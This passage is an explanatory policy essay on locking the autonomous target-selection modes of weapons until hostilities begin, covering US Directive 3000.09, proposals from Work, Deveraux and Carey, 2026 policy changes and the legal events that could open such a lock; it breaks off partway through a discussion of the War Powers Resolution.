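# Locking the autonomous modes of weapons until hostilities begin

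## What it means to lock an autonomous weapon in peacetime

A peacetime lock keeps an autonomous weapon from choosing and attacking targets by itself. The lock may be a device inside the weapon or an order to its operators. Someone with the proper authority lifts it once fighting has begun or a named official orders it lifted. Until then, a person has to approve each attack.

Suppose an armed uncrewed boat is patrolling a disputed strait where two navies are shadowing each other but nobody is shooting. The boat's software has a hunting mode that can search a stretch of water, pick out a warship of a listed class and fire a missile at it. In peacetime that mode is unavailable, and the operators ashore have no permission to turn it on. The boat still steers itself, tracks the ships it meets and sends pictures ashore. If war came, headquarters would unlock the mode, and the boat could keep fighting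 even if its radio were jammed.

This boat is imaginary, but most of its parts exist. In May 2026, the US company Seasats said that one of its uncrewed boats, which was monitoring shipping, had crossed the whole Taiwan Strait autonomously in five days and met several Chinese warships on the way (Taipei Times, 2026). Janes describes a surveillance demonstration off southern Taiwan in which two uncrewed boats searched a designated area, identified a target vessel and coordinated an escort for it. Taiwan has also developed and tested several armed uncrewed boats for use against an invasion fleet, Taiwan News reports. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) mentions Project Whiplash, a US effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

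Governments and scholars do not seem to be debating a standard proposal for a peacetime lock. Any account of the idea has to combine policy on weapon autonomy, orders on when forces may fire, the law on mines, the control of nuclear weapons and research on how crises become wars.

### Having the mode, deploying the weapon, switching it on

The US Department of Defense considers a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on weapon autonomy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). There is no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which adds that the US definition depends on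 what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

The important words for a peacetime lock are "once activated". Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, explains why in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). A person using a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating the weapon. A person using an autonomous weapon activates it first, and the weapon then finds a target that nobody had designated. Activation is therefore the last decision a person has to make, so a lock meant to keep people in charge has to act at or before that point.

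Public debate often conflates three facts about a weapon: that it has an autonomous mode, that a military has deployed it, and that someone has switched the mode on. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril have at least much of the capability an autonomous mode needs. Just Security reports that they can recognize and track targets and carry out the whole mission cycle themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on every attack. The drone's design and its operating procedures together keep it from doing everything its software could do. Some other weapons are restricted only by doctrine and policy, so a change of orders would be enough to lift the restriction.

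A weapon can also be deployed before it is activated. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine containing a torpedo. According to CNAS, a crew would anchor the mine to the ocean floor and then activate it, after which it would listen for hostile submarines, ignore surface ships and release its torpedo without human approval. The patrol boat in the strait is like a mine that a crew has laid but not yet activated, except that it moves among other people's ships.

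When outsiders cannot tell which mode a weapon was in, they may disagree about what kind of weapon it is. According to a 2021 United Nations report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

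### The orders that already govern firing

Armed forces restrained their weapons long before software could pull a trigger, and a peacetime lock would sit on top of the existing arrangements.

Engagement authority is the right, held by a named person or post, to decide that a target may be attacked. Who holds it depends on the target and the situation. For example, a ship's captain may hold it for a missile approaching the ship, while an admiral keeps it for more distant targets. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. In peacetime they normally permit self-defence against a hostile act, meaning an attack, and against hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. A competent authority can also declare a force hostile, which allows units to attack it without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent.

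Air defence also uses a simpler setting, the weapons control status, which governs how readily crews fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any target not positively identified as friendly.

All of these orders are given to people, who can interpret them according to the circumstances. An autonomous weapon needs more literal instructions, so the rules of engagement have to become a list of target signatures, a geographic area and a time limit. CNAS notes that designers have limited American weapons of this kind to particular classes of target stored in a library, and have restricted how large an area the weapons may search and for how long.

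The lock determines only whether the machine may select targets itself, and the rules still apply whether it is open or closed. If someone fires on the patrol boat while the lock is closed, the rules may well permit the boat to shoot back, but an operator ashore has to approve the shot. Opening the lock does not give anyone permission to attack a ship that the rules protect.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

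There are two common ways to keep a person involved once a weapon has found a target. With what specialists call a "human in the loop", the weapon waits for an operator to approve the target. With a "human on the loop", the weapon goes ahead while an operator watches and can halt it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop language because it suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, prefers to ask whether an accountable person made an informed decision before force was used.

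A peacetime lock lets a weapon fire only with an operator's approval, which rules out both supervised and unsupervised autonomy. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because forty contacts have appeared on the screen at once or the radio link has failed, the locked weapon holds its fire, whereas a supervised weapon would shoot.

Having a person approve each target is slow, and in some attacks it is unworkable. CNAS gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, each of which finds its own target within seconds. Requiring approval would take 40 operators, each watching one submunition. US policy treats this bomb as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the group of vehicles, but a swarm of boats would likewise need one operator per boat. Supervision may not work much better at that speed, because a person with two seconds to stop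 an attack is unlikely to manage it.

American doctrine nevertheless appears to be leaning towards supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that targeting guidance the US military approved in April 2026 foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates the action to ones in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. The guidance adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the passage describes an expectation rather than current practice. If that expectation comes true, a peacetime lock would mark the point at which human approval is replaced by a faster mode, either supervision or full autonomy.

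### Four states of a locked weapon

The weapon moves through four states: locked, authorized, active and locked again. The trigger is the event or declaration that permits the lock to be opened, such as an attack on the fleet. The key holder is the person, post or organization whose consent is needed to open it. For the patrol boat, the sequence would run as follows.

| State | What the boat can do | What moves it on |
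|---|---|---|
| Locked | Patrol, track and report; fire only when a person approves the attack | The trigger occurs and the key holder consents |
| Authorized | The same, but its operator now has the autonomous mode available | A commander decides to use the mode and the operator switches it on |
| Active | Select and attack targets itself, within limits of target type, area and time | The authorization expires, or the key holder withdraws it |
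| Locked again | Fire only with approval for each attack | A new trigger and new consent |

Authorization and activation are separate because different people should decide them. The top of the chain of command should decide whether the country is at war, but someone much closer to the scene should decide whether a particular boat starts searching for targets when fishing vessels are two miles away. A navy might authorize the mode for its whole fleet on the first day of a war and find that most boats never used it.

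An operator who switches the mode off returns the boat to the authorized state and can switch the mode on again a minute later. Relocking the mode removes that option. This may happen by order, or when a time-limited authorization lapses because the key holder has not renewed it. Relocking should count as a separate step in the sequence because it may be harder than the first locking, which is done in harbour with technicians beside the boat. When the mode has to be relocked, the boat is at sea, possibly damaged, and perhaps unable to receive signals.

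The lock can range from a written order, the weakest form, to a mechanism that would resemble the permissive action link, a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without an authorization code.

### Switches that operators already use

Parts of this sequence are routine. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, Horowitz estimated that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, and said that most of these systems use simple, predictable algorithms. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. A person normally controls it. If more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator can "flip on the algorithm", and the gun then picks out and shoots at incoming threats itself.

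In his earlier article, Horowitz identifies two human decisions here. Someone at command level has authorized the use of the gun to protect the ship, and an operator has switched it to automatic. These correspond to the authorized and active states. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems also have automatic modes, and both can quickly return from the active state to human control. CNAS calls this ability especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace.

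There is good evidence that crews can work with an autonomous mode that stays off most of the time. The evidence for locking that mode until hostilities begin is weaker. Horowitz does not link the Phalanx's automatic mode to the outbreak of war, and American ships relied on the gun against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea without any declaration of war. Its operators need the mode in peacetime because a missile may arrive then. The Phalanx also fires at objects already close to the ship, while the patrol boat would search for targets.

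LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A boat that patrolled a strait for weeks with its hunting mode on would search for far longer than a loitering weapon, which can fly only until its fuel runs out.

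### What the lock is for

The claimed purpose of a peacetime lock is to prevent a machine's mistake from starting a war while keeping the machine's speed available once a war has begun.

The case for locking the weapon in peacetime rests on how likely a false engagement is, meaning an attack the weapon should not have made, and how much harm it would do. CNAS judges that weapons that select their own targets carry a higher risk of such attacks than semi-autonomous ones. Sinking the wrong ship is a disaster even during a war, but in a tense peace it could also start one, because the other side may take the mistake for a deliberate first strike and retaliate.

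The case for unlocking autonomous modes once hostilities begin rests on the conditions of combat. Large raids overwhelm human operators, and jamming cuts the link they use to approve attacks. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainian drone pilots lost so many aircraft to Russian jamming that some Ukrainian weapons now finish the last kilometre of an attack on their own. Both conditions occur mostly in war. On a quiet patrol, the link usually works and the operator has a few minutes to think, so requiring approval does little harm. This is probably the best argument for locking the autonomous mode only in peacetime, rather than forbidding it or leaving it on at all times.

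A lock controlled from higher up adds a safeguard even if a commander must already authorize force and answer for it, as Horowitz says American law and policy require. That commander may be tired or misinformed, or may be a junior officer with wide discretion, and the lock would still hold if his judgement failed. It would not prevent mistakes in attacks that people approve, and a person could still sink the wrong ship while the autonomous modes were locked. Target misidentification lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to an analysis CNAS cites, and human operators made most of those misidentifications.

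A more serious doubt is that the lock provides almost all its value in the days before a possible war, when commanders also have the strongest reasons to ask for it to be opened. In an ordinary month it is easy to keep closed and prevents very little, since nobody has much reason to send the boat to find targets, and once war has begun it is open. In the days between, warships have put to sea with their transponders off, the radio link to the boat keeps dropping out, and nobody ashore knows whether the jamming is an exercise or the start of an attack. A false engagement would do the most damage then, but a locked boat that loses its link cannot fire back at a real attacker. If the key holder agrees to open the lock, the boats begin choosing targets while the two countries are still at peace, but if the key holder refuses and the attack is real, the boats may be sunk before they can fire their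 missiles.

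## Proposals and current government rules

Three proposals published in the United States between 2021 and 2026 come closest to a peacetime lock. They deal with who may switch on an autonomous mode, where and for how long, but mostly on the assumption that fighting has already started. The main American rule for weapons in peacetime is Directive 3000.09, which limits the autonomous weapons the armed services may develop and field.

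### Proposals for controlling the autonomous mode in battle

Robert Work wrote his seven principles for CNAS with armed conflict in mind, because he thinks the legal and moral questions are most acute there. Under the principle closest to a peacetime lock, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill someone. Work counts activating an autonomous weapon as such a decision, so it must go through a responsible chain of command, which also sets the rules of engagement and any special limits. Whoever authorizes the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.

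Once a person has made that decision, Work would let the weapon finish the attack unsupervised, within authorized limits of area and time. He opposes a blanket rule that a person must be able to stop the weapon at any step, partly because commanders might turn to unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. A lock could have the same effect. In the first hours of a war, a commander still waiting for permission to use the boats' hunting mode might fire a cruder weapon into the same stretch of sea.

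Work's principles do not cover the patrol boat in the disputed strait, because there is no armed conflict yet. A peacetime lock would put the authorization step before his sequence.

Brennan Deveraux offers a more detailed plan in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph published by the US Army War College. He argues that people always control an autonomous weapon, since they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He thinks American policy gives too little guidance on that last decision. He points out that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the Pentagon's short directive, which gives a commander little idea of what to do. He proposes four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

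Operators would earn a formal certification by completing coursework and assessed simulated missions. One organization, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for the doctrine for autonomous weapons. A lock would make this training more important, because crews would have almost no other experience of the autonomous mode before they needed it.

Under the second pillar, authority, written policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might have to approve the most controversial ones, which would hunt deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release others. Deveraux takes this from existing rules for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. He warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a regional commander, because he thinks that would turn "a tactical tool into a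 strategic weapon" and limit its use.

A lock controlled from the capital would do what Deveraux warns against, at least until it was opened. The two ideas are compatible if the national authority opens the lock once and then leaves each use to the commanders he has in mind. They conflict if the national authority wants to approve every use, or if it takes so long to open the lock that the brigade loses the battle first.

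The third pillar, restrictions, comes nearest to a rule for peacetime. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could prohibit attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. It could also restrict the weapons' use where an unintended attack "could have strategic implications". Almost any unintended attack in a tense strait would have such implications, so a strict reading of this restriction would keep the boat's hunting mode off for as long as peace lasted. But Deveraux mentions it only in passing and prefers limits that commanders set for each operation. Their staffs would work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The permitted targets could change with each phase.

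Accountability, the last pillar, covers what happens after a mistake. Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety. This record would help whoever decides whether to unlock an autonomous mode, although a mode that stayed locked would produce very few entries.

Deveraux then applies the pillars to imagined missions. In one, a swarm of small drones protects ground troops by flying into enemy drones. The commander's orders would state when an operator may activate the swarm, which could depend on the time, the enemy situation or the phase of the operation. If "phase of the operation" included the move from deterrence to combat, such a rule would amount to a peacetime lock. In another, loitering drones form an airborne minefield, and operators can return them to a semi-autonomous setting to let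 friendly or neutral traffic through.

These thought experiments rely on technology that doesn't exist yet, so they show only that the Army could write such orders. They also suggest how the limits might loosen under pressure. Deveraux would let a commander stop supervising the protective swarm if the unit came under attack, and he accepts less certainty about targets when enemy forces are overwhelming a position. Soldiers have good reasons to want that freedom, but in a crisis, a commander who only believes he is about to be overwhelmed would have the same reasons.

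The third proposal, Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), draws on the war in Ukraine and was published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Carey calls the requirement that a person approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". Approval requires a working link, time to decide and an operator who can give each decision enough attention, and Carey argues that conditions at the front have undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link in a zone that one Ukrainian commander puts at about 25 kilometres deep on each side, and operators report more engagements than they can properly review. Carey thinks an operator who approves machine-chosen targets within seconds is often just accepting the machine's choice.

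He would have commanders make two decisions beforehand. They would choose the weapon's program, meaning the targets it may attack, the rules it applies and its level of autonomy. They would also divide the area of operations into cells on a map and give each cell a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. Weapons would also carry certified ratings. A drone with a suitable rating might search for targets freely for an afternoon over empty enemy ground, but a cell containing a hospital would have a lower limit. The drone would carry the map and change mode by itself when it crossed a boundary or a time window closed. If its permission had expired, it would fall back to its most restrictive mode.

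This mechanism is the closest of the three to a lock, because the weapon stays restricted unless a person has made an exception for a particular place and time. A navy could use it as a peacetime lock by giving every cell in the strait the lowest limit until headquarters ordered otherwise.

Carey's risk classification would not produce that result by itself. He describes a low-risk cell as one with no civilians or friendly forces. An empty patch of sea with one foreign destroyer in it could therefore count as low risk in peacetime, even though sinking the destroyer might start a war. The classification would need another category for the political consequences of an attack, and someone senior enough to judge them. Carey says the main work is drawing the cells correctly and keeping them correct as the battle moves. In a busy strait, fishing boats moving between cells would change the cells'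 risk levels all day.

### What Directive 3000.09 controls

The Pentagon's rules apply at a much earlier stage than any of these proposals would. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

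In the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps attacks within the intended area and time, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. In the second, they look at test results, training, protection against tampering and a completed legal review. If the service later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings, it must seek both approvals again.

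A lock would not exempt a weapon from these reviews, because they cover weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The patrol boat would need both approvals even if its hunting mode had been locked since it left the shipyard.

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior reviews, though they still go through the ordinary approvals for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
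- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also by firing at objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Phalanx gun appears to fit the second exemption. Under the third, the navy could give the patrol boat a supervised mode for shooting down incoming missiles without the senior reviewers' approval, but the hunting mode would need it. The directive therefore already requires stricter review for the kind of mode that a peacetime lock is mainly meant to restrain. A navy could make the same distinction by locking the hunting mode in peacetime and leaving the boat's missile defence available.

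The directive does not cover mines, so the CAPTOR mine does not officially count as an autonomous weapon, as CNAS notes. The mine is an obvious candidate for a peacetime lock because it lies in place for months before anyone needs it, but a lock required only by this directive would miss this important case.

The directive also allows the senior reviews to be waived for urgent military need. Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver. The Department of Defense does not define urgent need or tie it to a state of war, so in principle the deputy secretary could grant a waiver during a crisis. The waiver clause does not mention the duty to follow the law of war or the general rules on testing, which appear elsewhere in the directive.

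The directive contains much less about weapons already in service. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, which may happen years before a crisis. After fielding, commanders must use the weapon with appropriate care, within the law of war and the rules of engagement, and in line with its testing and approval. The directive does not require them to wait for hostilities to begin, and it does not name an official who must release the autonomous mode in the field.

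The closest equivalent to a lock is a duty that the directive places on combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American forces in a region or for a particular function. They must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the four exemptions without specific approval from the senior reviewers. If the reviewers had approved the patrol boat only for attacks that an operator authorizes, the regional commander would need a new approval or a waiver to switch on its hunting mode, even after hostilities had begun. If they had approved the hunting mode from the start, he could use it in peacetime as far as the law and the rules of engagement allowed. The reviewers might be able to write a wartime condition into their approval, since it covers particular missions and surroundings, but the directive does not require one.

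A lock would fit easily into the directive's technical rules, which already require clear procedures for turning functions on and off, a display of the weapon's status and protection against tampering. Adding one to a weapon in service would mean more testing. Testers may have to examine each new operating state, and changing how the weapon moves between states can require them to retest the whole system.

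The boundary of the locked mode is less clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and the directive's examples include a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. An operator could therefore select a flotilla and let a locked boat choose which of its ships to attack. Just Security describes a similar case on land, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If "group" is read broadly, a weapon could choose many of its own targets while officially locked.

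The directive also sets a standard that any lock would have to meet. It defines reducing failures as lowering the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rules out minimizing that risk by never firing. A lock that often left ships undefended would fit badly with that definition.

### Changes in American policy during 2026

Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, ordered a new version of the directive. It gave the secretary of defence 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to its policy.

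The revision could determine what a lock has to cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. Such software already combines sensor reports and assigns tasks to many drones, and they expect it will soon select targets without an operator. A lock inside each drone boat might then achieve very little, because every boat could be in its restricted mode, attacking only the targets assigned to it, while a program ashore chose those targets. If the Pentagon adopted the wider definition, the program would need a lock too.

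The rest of American policy makes it doubtful that the revision will favour restraint. According to Just Security, the memorandum tells agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare. The April 2026 targeting doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A rule about peace and war might belong among those guidelines. But the Pentagon has not released the doctrine, and the only public edition is the outdated one from 2018, so a foreign navy would have trouble finding out whether such a rule existed.

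The Pentagon is also setting up a new command that may end up writing the orders for locking autonomous modes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to have a nominee for its first permanent commander by 7 January. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention preventing accidental war. The Pentagon will judge the command by how quickly it gets drones to the troops, so it may not be the best organization to write rules for keeping them locked.

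Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and return the weapon to manual control. The weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses, much as Deveraux recommends.

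These requirements would strengthen an operator's ability to take back control of an active weapon but would do little to determine when the weapon may become active. As Arms Control Today describes them, they apply in both peace and war. A boat designed to fight without a radio link probably could not satisfy the supervision requirement once a war had begun, and a rule covering both peace and war might have to be either loose enough for war or stricter than a navy at war would accept.

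The draft's one absolute rule bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The senators evidently thought some decisions should always stay with people, but they did not include decisions about conventional weapons among them. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI.

The committee's draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff introduced separate proposals. The Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed text into the draft, so the safeguards had support from both parties. However, the draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. It also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department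 proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year.

### Britain and the treaty talks

The Lieber Institute article quotes Britain's armed forces minister as arguing that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carey calls this a contradiction. The two statements are compatible if the minister meant that human approval is normally required but that someone can lift the requirement in an emergency, which is roughly what a peacetime lock provides.

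The phrase "when required" could refer to a declared war, a single raid with more missiles than the crew can handle, or a jammed radio link on an otherwise quiet day. A ship's captain could reasonably decide that a raid is too large for the crew, but few people would want him to decide that the country is at war. Until a government says which situation it means and who decides, an operator can't use the phrase as an instruction.

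International talks have focused on limits that apply whenever a weapon is used. Since 2016 a group of government experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the group agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and cannot transfer accountability to machines. According to Deveraux's summary, the group's 2023 report recommended proper training for operators and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation.

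None of these recommendations depends on whether a war has begun. This is unsurprising because the delegates have mainly discussed how to comply with the law of war, most of which applies once there is an armed conflict. A weapon could stay within every recommended limit on target, area and time and still sink a warship in peacetime. The recommendations would be useful for a locked weapon's active state, but they don't specify when the weapon may enter that state.

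States have been slow to agree on anything stronger. The United Nations wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July of that year that states had not achieved the core goals, partly because they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Russia objected in 2024 to introducing the term "meaningful human control" into the talks, arguing that it had no general relation to law and only politicized the discussion. States could accept a peacetime lock without agreeing on how much human control a weapon needs in combat, though they would still have to agree on which weapons to lock.

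### Whether a lock would legitimize the weapons

Campaigners who want autonomous weapons banned have reason to distrust a peacetime lock. A government that writes rules for unlocking the autonomous mode has already accepted that it will develop the mode, train crews to use it and plan for its use. Ministers could then cite the lock to defend the weapon against criticism. Once a navy owned a thousand boats with the software installed, only the lock would prevent their autonomous use, and the next government could quickly cancel the lock if it were just a written order.

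Some of the American texts support this worry, because the restraints they propose make the weapons easier to accept. Deveraux suggests that a habit of reporting and learning from accidents might appease critics of autonomous weapons, and he presents his restrictions as part of a plan for bringing the weapons into service. The Senate committee put its safeguards in the same bill that encouraged the Pentagon to use more autonomy.

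The reply is that many of these weapons will exist whether or not anyone locks them. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in February 2025, and CSIS considers it the closest anyone has come to a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Other weapons, such as the Altius drones, already have much of the software needed to do this. If a country has such weapons and will not accept a ban, a lock would reduce the danger of an accidental war. The country could still support a treaty later, or ban some uses outright, such as attacks on people, and lock the rest.

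This reply is convincing for weapons that a country would have fielded anyway, but weaker for weapons that leaders might otherwise have refused. The Pentagon leaders who rejected the LOCAAS loitering weapon might have found it harder to say no if its supporters could have promised that its search mode would stay locked until a war began. Yet those leaders were worried about how the weapon would behave while it was searching, which a peacetime lock would not have changed.

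## What event opens the lock

A peacetime lock needs a rule for when peacetime ends. Law and military practice offer five possible tests: a declaration of war, the legal existence of an armed conflict, a government's finding that its forces are in "hostilities", an order declaring a particular force hostile, and an attack on the unit itself. Diplomats, judges, legislators and commanders developed these tests for other purposes, such as protecting prisoners or restraining a president. The tests differ widely in who applies them and how long that takes.

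| Trigger | Who decides | How fast | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | A legislature or head of state | A day or more, and often never | None beyond the declaration itself |
| Armed conflict | Government lawyers at the time, perhaps a court later | At the first shot in theory, years later in a disputed case | Force between states, or prolonged violence involving an organized group |
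| Finding of hostilities | In the United States, the president and his lawyers | Hours to weeks | Facts about the fighting, such as its scale and the danger to troops |
| Declared hostile force | A senior authority named in the rules of engagement | Minutes, or in advance | Intelligence about who the enemy is |
| Hostile act or hostile intent | The commander on the scene | Seconds to minutes | Signs of an attack or an imminent one |

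### A declaration of war

Under Article I of the Third Hague Convention of 1907, hostilities "must not commence without previous and explicit warning". The warning can be a declaration of war that gives reasons, or an ultimatum that threatens war. The government must also notify neutral countries without delay, and may do so by telegraph.

A declaration has advantages as a trigger. It is public and dated, so both sides know about it, and a government is unlikely to issue one by mistake. An operator ashore would not have to interpret a radar track or guess what a foreign captain intends.

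However, the convention puts the duty to warn on the side that starts the war. It applies only between states that have joined it, and it sets no minimum period of notice, so an attacker could give notice a few minutes before firing. If the attacker gives no warning, the defender's boats stay locked until its own government acts. The US Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, about as quickly as any legislature is likely to move, but Japanese aircraft had already sunk or damaged much of the Pacific battle fleet.

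States have also largely stopped declaring war. Congress last did so in June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and Britain last did so in January 1942, against Thailand. Both countries later fought in Korea and Iraq without declaring war, as Britain did against Argentina over the Falklands. Congress did not declare war on Iran in 2026. Russia called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation".

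Some of the few declarations of war since 1945 came after fighting had started. Georgia declared a state of war in August 2008 when it was already fighting Russia, and Israel's government did so the day after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In December 1989, Panama's assembly announced that the country was in a state of war because of American aggression, by which it meant sanctions and military pressure. The United States invaded five days later, and President George H. W. Bush cited the announcement when he explained the invasion. The announcement was angry rhetoric, but it would have opened a lock tied to declarations.

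A government could declare war just to unlock its weapons' autonomous modes. That seems unlikely, because a declaration can also bring emergency powers at home and new legal duties for neutral countries. A bigger danger is that a war begins and is never declared. Commanders would then be fighting with those modes locked, and they would soon look for a way around the rule.

### The legal existence of an armed conflict

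Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between two parties, even if one of them does not recognize a state of war. The diplomats who drafted it knew that governments could otherwise escape their obligations by avoiding the word "war".

The conventions do not define armed conflict. The usual definition comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia prosecuted for crimes committed in 1992. His lawyers argued that there had been no armed conflict in the area at the time. The appeals chamber rejected this in October 1995 and held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". Violence between a government and an organized armed group, or between such groups, counts only if it is protracted.

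This trigger could open the lock at the first shot between two states, without waiting for a parliament to meet. It would be slower against an armed group, because the violence would have to be protracted. A single missile from a militia on the coast would not meet that condition, so a boat with its autonomous mode locked under this rule would still need an operator's approval to shoot back.

No official has the job of announcing when fighting crosses the threshold. Government lawyers give an opinion, other governments may disagree, and a court may rule years later, as the tribunal did in Tadić's case. Lawyers also disagree about where the threshold lies. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the conventions, treats even a brief clash between two countries' armed forces as an armed conflict. A committee of the International Law Association concluded in 2010 that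 an armed conflict requires fighting of some intensity. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015, the two countries did not go to war, but there was arguably an armed conflict on the first view and probably none on the second. Neither a programmer writing the boat's software nor a key holder with five minutes to decide can settle that disagreement.

A low threshold suits the law's original purpose, because if lawyers apply the Geneva Conventions a little too early, some prisoners and wounded soldiers receive protection sooner than the law required. If the same threshold unlocked the autonomous modes of weapons, applying it too early would make those modes available during a clash that both governments might still want to contain.

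The broad view of armed conflict would also let an accident open the lock. Suppose an operator ashore misidentifies a ship and approves an attack, and the locked boat sinks a foreign destroyer. One state has now used armed force against another, so under that view an armed conflict exists. The whole fleet's hunting mode then becomes available when another mistake would be most dangerous.

A government could abuse this trigger by citing a different conflict. American forces have been fighting one armed group or another for most of the years since 2001. If the rule required only "an armed conflict", fighting in Syria could unlock the autonomous mode of a boat in the Taiwan Strait. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the opponent and the area.

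### A finding of "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities" or a situation where they are clearly imminent. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end the forces' involvement within 60 days of the date the report was due, with up to 30 more days if they need it to withdraw safely. In practice, the president and his lawyers decide whether hostilities exist, and courts have generally declined to rule on the question.

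Congress did not define "hostilities". The House committee that worked on the resolution said it preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and could include a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. On that reading, the two navies shadowing each other in the strait could already be in hostilities, and the lock would be open before anyone had done anything wrong. In 1975 lawyers for the State and Defense Departments gave Congress a much narrower definition, which required American units to be actively exchanging fire with an opponent.

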